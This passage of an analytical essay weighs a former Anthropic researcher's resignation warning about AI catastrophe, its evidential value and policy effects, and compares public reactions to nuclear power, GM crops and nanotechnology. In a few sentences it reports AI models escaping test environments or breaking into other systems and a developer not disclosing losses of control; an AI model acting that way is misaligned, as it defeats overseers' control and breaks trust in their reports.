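Still, an insider has some advantages. Coxon gave up stock to speak. Anthropic's employees must stay six months before their stock vests, and he left after four. The company was preparing to go public at a valuation that some investors thought could reach $2 trillion, so he may have lost a lot of money. Economists call this a costly signal, an act that sincere people are more willing to perform than insincere ones. It is good evidence that Coxon believed what he wrote, but people also make sacrifices for false beliefs. Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs, so they probably gave up less by speaking.

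He also knew things that an outside panel could not. He told reporters that Anthropic staff described the next year or two as "crunch time", which is useful evidence of what they expect. But he did not reveal a hidden defect in a product, and he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He said he was worried about what the pressure to win would lead to, which is a forecast about companies and about systems that don't exist yet.

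The story is also easy to repeat. A young man who quits his job because he fears the end of the world is much easier to remember than a hearing or a report with hundreds of references. Bengio and Stuart Russell testified to a Senate subcommittee in 2023, yet Sam Silverman, a policy adviser quoted in Hindustan Times, said this was the first time most politicians had actually heard from a researcher. If that is right, most politicians had paid no attention to the earlier testimony.

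### Reasons for doubt

Hubinger's 10% is a personal probability, and another well-informed person could choose 1% or 50% without making an obvious mistake. Surveys of AI researchers have shown how much such figures depend on the wording of the question. His estimate is useful evidence that a senior researcher takes extinction seriously, but legislators can't use it in a cost-benefit calculation as if somebody had measured it.

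Insiders also share a culture. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, has always presented itself as the more safety-minded company, so it probably attracts people who are already worried about AI. They work together and read many of the same papers. Researchers who call this "crunch time" may have reached that conclusion separately, or they may have picked up the phrase from one another.

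Some critics see such warnings as promotion, because saying that a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful. Coxon expected this and wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". The charge is weak in his case, since he gave up his stake in the company. It is more plausible for the chief executives, but their call for a slowdown worked poorly as promotion, at least at first, since AI-related shares fell worldwide on the next trading day.

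Other critics think the motive was political. Taylor Budowich, who runs a group that supports Trump's AI agenda, called the demands for government regulation "naked political activism". If the insiders had coordinated, that would be a reason to treat their warnings as a single piece of evidence, but it wouldn't make them false.

### How far should a warning move anyone?

Suppose a senator thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe like the one Coxon described unless governments intervene. The odds are then 1 to 19. Suppose also that a warning like Coxon's is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. Using Bayes' rule, the senator multiplies the odds by three and gets 3 to 19, which is a probability of 3/22, or about 14%.

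That is nearly three times the original belief, though the odds are still about six to one against. The result depends heavily on the invented ratio of three, and much of the argument about Coxon's motives is about what that ratio should be. Someone who thinks Anthropic's culture would produce such warnings whether or not the danger was real should use a ratio of one and stay at 5%.

Now suppose five colleagues give the warning. If each had separate evidence, the senator could multiply the odds by three five times, reaching 243 to 19, or a belief of about 93%. This would be a serious mistake if all five had seen the same test results and discussed them with each other. The senator would already have learned from the first warning how someone inside the company interprets those results. The other four would probably say the same thing whether or not the danger was real, so each of their warnings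 has a ratio close to one, and belief stays at about 14%. Colleagues usually know a few different things, however. If each of the four later warnings had a ratio of 1.2, belief would rise to about 25%.

Hubinger and Marks worked at the same company as Coxon and spoke after he did. Their support adds fairly little to the case that AI will kill people, but much more to the case that people at Anthropic believe it could, which is what Coxon had claimed. Josh Engels, a former safety researcher at Google DeepMind, gave NBC a similar warning that week. His evidence is somewhat more independent because he had worked at a different company. However, he has since joined METR, as has Joe Benton, a former Anthropic team leader who also gave NBC a warning.

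The ratio should also be lower because the public hears only from the people who speak out. Suppose 1,000 researchers work at the leading companies, and each has a 0.3% chance of resigning in public alarm in a given year if the danger is real and a 0.1% chance if it isn't. If a researcher picked in advance resigns, the ratio is three. But the chance that at least one of the 1,000 resigns is about 95% if the danger is real and 63% if it isn't, so the ratio for "somebody resigned" is only 1.5. That would raise the senator's belief from 5% to about 7%. An anonymous survey of everyone at the companies would be more informative than any single resignation, because it would include the people who are not worried.

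### Did the resignation change policy?

Members of Congress responded to Coxon's resignation within a day or two, and several of the responses were about him personally. But several Republican senators told Roll Call that there was no in-depth discussion of AI regulation at their policy lunch a week after he resigned.

It is much less clear that anyone's beliefs changed. Many of the members who spoke up were promoting policies they already wanted. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced their plan to ban superintelligence on 3 September, five days before the resignation. Representative Ted Lieu had introduced his kill-switch bill in July. This resembles Zelizer's finding that briefings mostly persuade legislators who already lean towards a bill. The best evidence of a changed belief would be a member reversing an earlier position, but no prominent member seems to have done so.

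The case for an effect on action is weaker still, because most of the measures had started earlier.

| Measure | Before 8 September | By early December |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, House | Draft in June, introduced 23 July | Under revision |
| Klobuchar–Cruz–Thune bill, Senate | Thune discussing it in July | Stalled |
| AI Kill Switch Act, House | Introduced 23 July | Not passed |
| California auditor laws | Passed by the legislature | Signed 9 September |
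| California executive order on AI | No sign of it | Issued 18 September |
| White House accord | No sign of it | Signed 29 September, voluntary |

Coxon's warning can't have won any votes for California's AI auditing laws, because the legislature had passed them by the end of its session on 31 August, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Newsom signed the laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, the day after Coxon resigned, and CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that his office called them the first such standards in the country.

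It could have affected only Newsom's decision whether to sign, which he had until 30 September to make. Even that is doubtful, since he signed three child-safety bills the next day and seems to have been working through many bills. The laws are also milder than they sound. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that they set rules for who may audit AI systems but don't require any developer to have an audit.

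Newsom's executive order is a more plausible effect of the September warnings. It moved some of the laws' deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing independent verifiers inside frontier AI companies. Its timing is consistent with such an effect, but Amodei's essay could explain the timing at least as well as Coxon's resignation could.

The same problem affects the accord, which had several possible causes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that models had escaped their test environments or got into other systems, and the accord commits companies to preventing unintended hacking. That wording fits the incidents much better than it fits a warning about extinction. Company leaders had also been calling for more caution before Coxon did. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist were among those who signed a July statement about possibly needing to buy time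 for safety work, according to the Greek-language insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*. With midterm elections coming, politicians of both parties also had reason to be seen doing something about AI.

The resignation may even have made legislation harder. Trump had earlier said he favoured kill switches, but after the warnings he called the danger a hoax, and Republican senators who wanted a bill had to disagree with him in public. The Senate talks stalled within three weeks. Ordinary obstacles, such as the dispute over state laws and the few working days left before the election, could also explain the stall.

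The resignation probably made Washington act sooner on things it was already considering, but there is little sign that it changed what Washington was willing to require. Dated drafts would test this better than people's recollections. If the Senate negotiators or the White House published their drafts from before and after 8 September, researchers could see which provisions were added or removed, and when.

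## Whether findings from nuclear power, GM crops and other disputed technologies apply to AI

Good surveys of attitudes to AI go back only about a decade, but researchers have studied public reactions to nuclear power since the 1970s and to genetically modified (GM) crops since the 1990s. Those findings may not apply to AI, but they might help predict how people will respond to warnings about it.

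A finding about one technology applies to another only if the mechanism that produced it is present in both. People often oppose a nuclear waste store near their homes because they would bear the danger while people elsewhere got the electricity. This finding should also apply to data centres, which burden their neighbours for the benefit of distant users, and most Americans do oppose new data centres in their own area. The finding doesn't help predict attitudes to chatbots, because a chatbot isn't located near anyone's home.

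If the mechanism behind a finding is also present in the case of AI, the finding plausibly applies to AI too. Direct evidence is still necessary, because something else about AI could cancel the mechanism's effect. A finding counts here as supported if studies of AI show the same pattern, contradicted if they show a different one, and untested if nobody has studied a close enough case.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

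In the late 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues in Oregon asked four groups to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies. Students and members of the League of Women Voters both ranked nuclear power as the most dangerous, even though they knew that it killed few people in an average year. Risk experts ranked it twentieth and put motor vehicles first. The experts' rankings mostly followed estimates of how many people each hazard killed.

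The groups also rated each hazard on nine characteristics, such as whether people took the risk voluntarily and whether it could kill many people at once. They rated nuclear power at or near the worst end of nearly every scale. Slovic later reduced such characteristics to two main factors. The first, dread, is how uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal a hazard seems, and the second is how new, invisible and poorly understood it is. Dread better predicted how risky people thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted governments to regulate it.

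Warnings about frontier AI describe something uncontrollable, catastrophic, new and poorly understood, so the same mechanism could well affect how people judge it. But Slovic's results mostly explain why people on average fear one hazard more than another. They explain much less about why some people fear a hazard and others don't, which is the kind of disagreement found in most disputes about AI.

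In *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, Michel and Siegrist (2026) adapted Slovic's method to AI. In March 2025, 923 Swiss adults rated 17 tasks from 0 to 100 on how far AI rather than a human should do them, how risky an error would be, and how objective the task was.

| Task | Preferred share for AI | Risk if it goes wrong | Objectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
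| Searching for information | 67 | 40 | 59 |
| Programming software | 62 | 52 | 62 |
| Investing a pension fund | 40 | 65 | 58 |
| Making a medical diagnosis | 33 | 72 | 65 |
| Composing a song | 33 | 25 | 33 |
| Driving a car | 28 | 71 | 60 |
| Delivering a court judgment | 22 | 71 | 63 |

People wanted about as little AI in composing a song as in diagnosing an illness, although they thought a bad song carried far less risk. Across the 17 tasks, the correlation between risk and the preferred share for AI is only about −0.3, which could easily be chance. Risk became a clear predictor once Michel and Siegrist allowed for objectivity. Each 10 extra points of risk then went with roughly 6 or 7 points less AI. (The paper prints a much smaller coefficient, but it lies outside its own confidence interval and is probably a misprint.)

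This is decent evidence that perceived risk makes people warier of using AI, but Michel and Siegrist didn't measure dread or novelty, and none of their tasks could cause a catastrophe. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to Slovic's finding about regulation. People who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity had a much stronger preference than others for rules that put safety ahead of innovation, but differed less on who should make the rules.

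The evidence therefore supports the link between perceived risk and demand for strict rules in the case of AI. No one has tested whether dread and unfamiliarity are what make AI seem risky. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier surveys, finds that people's main concerns are losing jobs, privacy and control. Only loss of control is close to what Slovic meant by dread, so his theory may fit other kinds of AI better than the kind most people have in mind.

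### Trust in place of knowledge

People who can't judge a hazard themselves may instead ask whether they trust whoever manages it. *Perception of Hazards* (Siegrist and Cvetkovich, 2000) tested this by asking 91 people about 25 technologies and activities. Trust in the authorities correlated strongly with seeing less risk and more benefit when people knew little about a hazard, but there was no significant correlation when they knew it well.

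Few people can judge a frontier model's safety, so the public probably relies on trust even more than it does with most hazards. In *Trust and Risk Perception*, Siegrist (2019) acknowledges that other researchers have often questioned how important trust is, and argues that the form of trust people rely on matters as well as its strength. It therefore matters which kind of trust a study measures.

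Michel and Siegrist measured several forms of trust. People who trusted AI providers and their regulators more also trusted AI itself more, and those who trusted AI more wanted it to do more. Believing that AI could intentionally do bad things or give wrong advice made no detectable difference to how much people wanted to use it. Someone can evidently suspect AI of bad intentions and still let it plan their investments. This would help explain why worry about AI can coexist with heavy use of it.

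Michel and Siegrist also conclude that trust mattered about equally for objective and subjective tasks, which they think conflicts with the finding from 2000. By that finding, trust should matter less for a song, which anyone can judge, than for a medical diagnosis, which most patients can't check. But their model accounted for 25% of the variation in preferences for objective tasks and only 6% for subjective ones, which fits the older finding. The comparison is rough, because the subjective group had only two tasks, composing a song and writing a novel. The two studies also measured different things, with the older one covering views on risks and benefits and this one covering how much AI people want.

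The evidence supports a link between trust and acceptance of AI, at least for everyday tasks. It is still unsettled whether trust matters most where people know least. Both studies are correlational, so people might trust a company because they like its product rather than the reverse.

Neither study tested trust in a source that warns of danger. Nuclear operators usually told the public that their plants were safe, so people who trusted them saw less risk. The heads of leading AI companies have said that their technology could be catastrophic. People who trust them might therefore see more risk, while those who don't might dismiss the warnings as marketing. If so, the usual link between trust and lower perceived risk would weaken or even reverse for extinction risk. Pollsters could easily check this by asking the same people whether they trust AI executives and how likely they think a catastrophe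 is.

### Values and the reading of evidence

The legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues argue in *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment* that groups credit or dismiss evidence about risk in ways that support their view of how society should be organised. People with individualistic values, who admire commerce and industry, tend to discount technological dangers because accepting them would justify restrictions on business. People with egalitarian values, who are more suspicious of business, tend to take these dangers more seriously.

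Kahan's team tested the theory on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, because few Americans had an opinion about it. About 1,850 people took part, and some of them read balanced information about its risks and benefits. The team's own summary, the Cultural Cognition Project's *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology*, reports that these readers divided along lines that matched their values instead of converging. Individualists who also favoured social hierarchy mostly saw benefits, while egalitarians who also favoured collective responsibility mostly saw risks.

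The experiment also undermined the expectation that the public would come to like nanotechnology as it learned more about it. Many commentators had expected this because polls showed that people who knew about nanotechnology liked it. But the people who had already heard of it were disproportionately individualists, who would probably have liked it anyway. The same caution applies to polls in which heavy users of AI are less worried about it than people who never use it.

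Values are related to attitudes to AI as well. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022) reports a spring 2021 survey of 3,524 American adults about AI in general and six uses of it, including predictive policing, medical diagnosis and weapons. Individualism, egalitarianism, a general dislike of risk and scepticism about technology were all important predictors of people's attitudes. The researchers assumed in their statistical model that values influence attitudes and not the reverse. That is reasonable for AI in 2021, when few people had thought much about it, but the survey can't confirm it.

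The direction of the divide has been less predictable than Kahan's theory suggests. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that more conservative people were more averse to consequential AI. In September 2026, however, liberals were more worried than conservatives that AI would end humanity. The two results concern different fears, and conservatism isn't the same as individualism. Still, anyone who had predicted partisan attitudes from the 2021 paper alone would probably have been wrong about which side was more worried.

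Political identity only partly explains support for AI rules. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found only modest differences between left and right over whether governments or companies should regulate AI. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that support depended heavily on whether people thought existing EU regulation was adequate, and not only on partisan cues. But attitudes were more political among people who saw AI as a risk than among those who saw it as an opportunity, so political division could grow if more people become worried about AI.

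Evidence supports a link between people's values and their attitudes to AI. Kahan's more important claim is that the same balanced evidence drives groups with different values further apart, and this has not been tested for catastrophic AI risk. Researchers could measure people's values, give a random half of them a neutral account of the Hugging Face attack, and see whether people with different values disagree more in the half that read it. If they did, publishing more evidence could deepen the dispute between the parties, at least among people who had no opinion before.

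### How institutions behaved last time

In May 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident on the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. British ministers at first said there would be no lasting effect. In June the government banned farmers in the area from moving or slaughtering their sheep. It said the ban would last about three weeks, but the last restrictions ended in 2012. Government scientists had relied on research on clay soils, which bind caesium, but the hills had acid peat soils, where grass kept absorbing it.

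The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed these farmers, whose local knowledge Collins and Evans later cited as real expertise. The farmers had seen scientists ignore that knowledge and then announce forecasts that turned out wrong. They also remembered the 1957 fire at the nearby Windscale nuclear site and how secretive officials had been about it. Many suspected that some of the contamination was older than Chernobyl and that the government was hiding this. Scientists later acknowledged that about half of the caesium had come from sources other than Chernobyl, including weapons tests and Windscale.

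Wynne concluded that the farmers judged the scientists' claims partly by how the scientists and their institutions had behaved. This was sensible, because a farmer who can't measure caesium can easily remember whether the last official assurance was true.

The European research project Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe (PABE) found something similar for GM crops. Around 1999, Wynne and colleagues ran 55 focus groups in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Officials and companies believed that the public was ignorant of the science and wanted zero risk. Participants did know little about genetics, but they did not expect zero risk. They wanted to know who would benefit from GM crops, who had decided that they were necessary, and whether regulators could control large companies. They often brought up mad cow disease. British ministers had said it posed no danger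 to people, until the government admitted in 1996 that it probably did. This admission about beef affected how people judged later assurances about other food.

In *From Bio to Nano*, Kearnes, Grove-White and colleagues describe how the British regulatory system made the dispute over GM crops worse. They interviewed ten people active in the debate, including officials, scientists and campaigners. An advisory committee assessed GM crops one at a time, for direct risks to health and the environment. Its former chairman said it was easy to approve a single crop, but that the effects would add up if every farmer grew such crops, and asked, "Where is the mechanism to put it all together?" The committee also had no remit to consider corporate control of food. Ministers still cited its findings as if they answered every objection, and the government lost credibility.

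Critics of this account, including some interviewees, blamed campaign groups and the press for frightening the public. Kearnes and colleagues reasonably reply that the big campaign groups mostly followed public unease. Friends of the Earth took up the issue only in 1998. However, Wynne helped to write this paper, the PABE report and the Cumbrian study, so the three are less independent than they look. Interviews and focus groups also show how people reason, but not how common each line of reasoning is.

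People's past experience of technology companies almost certainly affects how they respond to claims about AI safety, because several of the companies involved already had a reputation. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* reports that some Americans worried about AI in the hands of companies they distrusted, such as Facebook. Facebook earned that distrust through its social network, much as officials in Cumbria had earned distrust before Chernobyl. But one survey answer is weak evidence, and no one seems to have done fieldwork like Wynne's to test the effect for frontier AI.

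If Wynne is right, OpenAI's failure to disclose most of its losses of control will make people trust it less on other matters too. Regulators who assess one model at a time could also repeat the GM committee's mistake, by finding each model acceptable without anyone considering the combined effect of thousands of companies using such models.

### When one accident changes policy

Germany reversed its nuclear policy within months of a single accident. In autumn 2010, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of the country's reactors by an average of 12 years. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami struck the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Within days, Merkel ordered the shutdown of Germany's oldest reactors. On 30 June, parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close all the others by 2022. The last three closed in April 2023.

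The Fukushima accident provided little new information about Germany's reactors. Germany doesn't have tsunamis on that scale, and in May its reactor safety commission judged the plants fairly robust. But the accident showed that a rich, technically advanced country could have a meltdown, and Merkel said this had changed her view of the risk.

Germany was also unusually ready to change course. It had a strong anti-nuclear movement and a Green party that had been in government. A 2002 law had already provided for a nuclear exit, so parliament was largely returning to a plan that Merkel had delayed. An important state election came two weeks after the accident. Britain and France kept their nuclear programmes after the same accident. An accident can therefore reverse policy where an organised opposition already has an alternative ready, but it rarely does so by itself.

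The nearest AI equivalent so far is the Hugging Face attack. Congress had bills ready, much as Germany had a plan to phase out nuclear power, but passed none of them. But the attack killed nobody, and many Americans seem not to have heard of it, so Congress's inaction does not contradict the finding, which remains untested for AI.

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) offers a framework for explaining why an event that experts consider minor can have large effects on society. News organisations, campaigners and officials pass on information about the event and may amplify or weaken the public's reaction to it. The framework could describe both Germany's reaction to Fukushima and the muted reaction to the Hugging Face attack, so it can't predict how strongly the public will react to the next AI incident.

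### Is nanotechnology the next GM?

In the early 2000s, many people asked whether the public would reject nanotechnology as Europeans had rejected GM crops. Both technologies were new, had enthusiastic backers who promised an industrial revolution, and involved changes that nobody could see. In 2003 the campaign group ETC called for an immediate moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. Kearnes and colleagues thought comparing the two directly had limited value, but expected nanotechnology to need much broader public debate than GM crops had received.

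John Gastil worked with Kahan on the nanotechnology experiment. According to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Survey Finds Emotional Reactions to Nanotechnology*, he said it was fair to expect that, once nanotechnology had a higher profile, attitudes to it might divide as they had over nuclear power or climate change.

Nanotechnology met less public opposition than GM crops. Protesters disrupted some public meetings in France, and the EU introduced labelling rules, but no mass movement formed and shops did not withdraw products. Manufacturers put nanoparticles in sunscreens and electronics without much public reaction. The main Covid-19 vaccines use fat nanoparticles to carry their active ingredient, but the bitter disputes over those vaccines were seldom about nanotechnology.

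Gastil's forecast depended on nanotechnology becoming prominent, which for most people it never did, so the forecast wasn't exactly wrong. Kahan's experiment showed how people responded when researchers made them pay attention to nanotechnology, but outside the experiment few politicians or newspapers gave people a reason to. Forecasters often forget that a laboratory result can show how people would divide over a subject without showing that they will ever think about it.

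Checking whether the causes of opposition to GM food also applied to nanotechnology would have predicted the public's reaction better than listing similarities between the two technologies, though this is easier to see in hindsight. GM soya reached British supermarkets in 1996, the year the government admitted the danger of mad cow disease. The soya was mixed into ordinary food, so shoppers couldn't avoid it, and it offered them no obvious benefit. Nanotechnology didn't arrive just after a similar scandal, and people could see the benefit of products such as better sunscreen.

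Andrew Maynard, who studies the risks of new technologies, draws a more hopeful lesson from the same history. In 2023 he and Sean Dudley argued that AI developers should learn from the nanotechnology community, which brought in social scientists, ethicists and the public early on. That was probably worth doing, and may have helped keep the public calm. But the public might have been just as calm without it, because most of the products were dull. We can't tell, because there is no comparable case in which nanotechnology was developed without involving the public.

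The outcome also gives little reassurance about AI. Obscurity seems to have protected nanotechnology from controversy, and AI is anything but obscure.

### The search for lessons

Most of the literature comparing AI with older technologies is about which institutions to copy rather than how people judge evidence. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He finds no perfect match. He recommends a nuclear-style regime for AI that is very dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on physical equipment that inspectors can monitor, and looser arrangements like the internet's for AI that poses little risk.

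Vermeer suggests that public fear of AI may never match fear of nuclear weapons. Discussions of nuclear war involved concrete scenarios, and people had seen what the bombs did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Descriptions of an AI catastrophe lacked that detail when he wrote. This is a reason to doubt that findings about nuclear dread will fully apply to AI, though public fear could grow quickly if an AI system killed many people.

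*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many point out important differences between the two technologies. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear technology, and AI software is much harder to monitor than uranium. There is also no international agreement about AI's dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima.

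Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because it gives people concepts for discussing rivalry between states, makes radical proposals seem open to discussion, and shows what won't work. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology through the Baruch Plan. According to one of the works Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. A plan for AI that locked in one country's lead would probably meet the same objection.

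A comparison with nuclear policy can suggest that a similar policy would fail for AI, but it can't establish this without evidence of why the nuclear policy succeeded or failed and whether the same cause is present now. Cautionary lessons therefore have to meet the same test as encouraging ones. The cautionary lesson of the Baruch Plan probably does apply to AI, since rival governments still judge a proposal by who gains from it.

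In *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the historians Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser use nuclear secrecy, one of their three cases, to warn against letting governments control too much information. Before the Second World War, the physicist Leo Szilard tried to get colleagues to hold back papers on nuclear fission. Soviet scientists noticed that the papers had stopped, concluded that weapons were a serious possibility, and pressed Moscow harder to act. When AI companies stop publishing, others may also treat that as evidence.

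The second case is genetic engineering in the 1970s. Biologists voluntarily paused some experiments and met in 1975 at Asilomar, in California, to agree on safety rules. Vermeer treats this as a success for shared norms among researchers. Aidinoff and Kaiser think the scientists get too much credit. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the mayor refused to leave the matter to Harvard and MIT, and a local board held public meetings twice a week through the autumn of 1976. The city then adopted rules stricter than the federal ones and later became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

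Aidinoff and Kaiser conclude that public participation was essential for building trust. Cambridge's experience is consistent with this, but a city with two of the world's leading research universities might have attracted the industry anyway. Two careful accounts of the same events also offer very different lessons, which shows how much an analogy depends on where the author ends the story.

Their remaining case, the polygraph or lie detector, is the most relevant to standards of proof because it shows that institutions can treat the same weak evidence differently. In the 1920s an American court excluded polygraph results because scientists did not generally accept the method. Employers had no such rule, and by 1983 organisations outside the federal government were giving more than a million tests a year to job applicants and staff, despite thin evidence that the tests worked. Facial recognition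 is a direct parallel in AI, as it has spread widely among police forces and private companies despite well-documented errors.

### What is different about AI

Several features of AI could stop the older findings from applying, and the most obvious is that people use it every day. Few people handle uranium, and shoppers gained little from GM soya, but chatbots help people with tasks such as homework and letters to landlords. Slovic's work suggests that people tolerate a risk better when they choose it and feel in control, so everyday use might reduce fear of AI in general. However, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that people who expected to benefit from AI were more supportive of using it but showed no clear difference in their views on governing it, so companies can't assume that satisfied customers will oppose regulation.

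Everyday use of chatbots could also give people a false sense that they understand frontier AI, a problem that nuclear power did not have. Someone who has used a chatbot for two years may feel knowledgeable and rely less on experts, as in Siegrist and Cvetkovich's study. But they will have learned very little about whether an unreleased model could escape a test environment.

Private control of the evidence has precedents. Tobacco companies hid what they knew, and makers of GM crops supplied much of the data that regulators used to assess the crops. However, the sheep farmers Wynne studied could check official forecasts against what happened to their own animals. Members of the public cannot check claims about a company's internal model in this way, so they may have to rely even more on the company's track record.

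Developers who warn of catastrophe also have a partial precedent in the biologists who called for a moratorium on their own work before the Asilomar conference. But most of them worked at universities and they did pause the work, whereas AI executives have warned of extinction while continuing to sell and develop AI.

AI was not yet a partisan issue when the Annenberg researchers studied it in 2025, so findings from climate politics may have been a poor guide to AI until recently. Kahan's work may become more relevant as liberals and conservatives disagree more about AI.

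AI is changing quickly, which affects all of these comparisons. Slovic could survey people about nuclear power over many years while reactors stayed much the same. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues surveyed people about AI in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and Michel and Siegrist ran their survey more than a year before the Hugging Face attack. Hatz warns that the most relevant analogy may change faster than researchers can study it. Asking the same people the same questions every few months would show which findings last.
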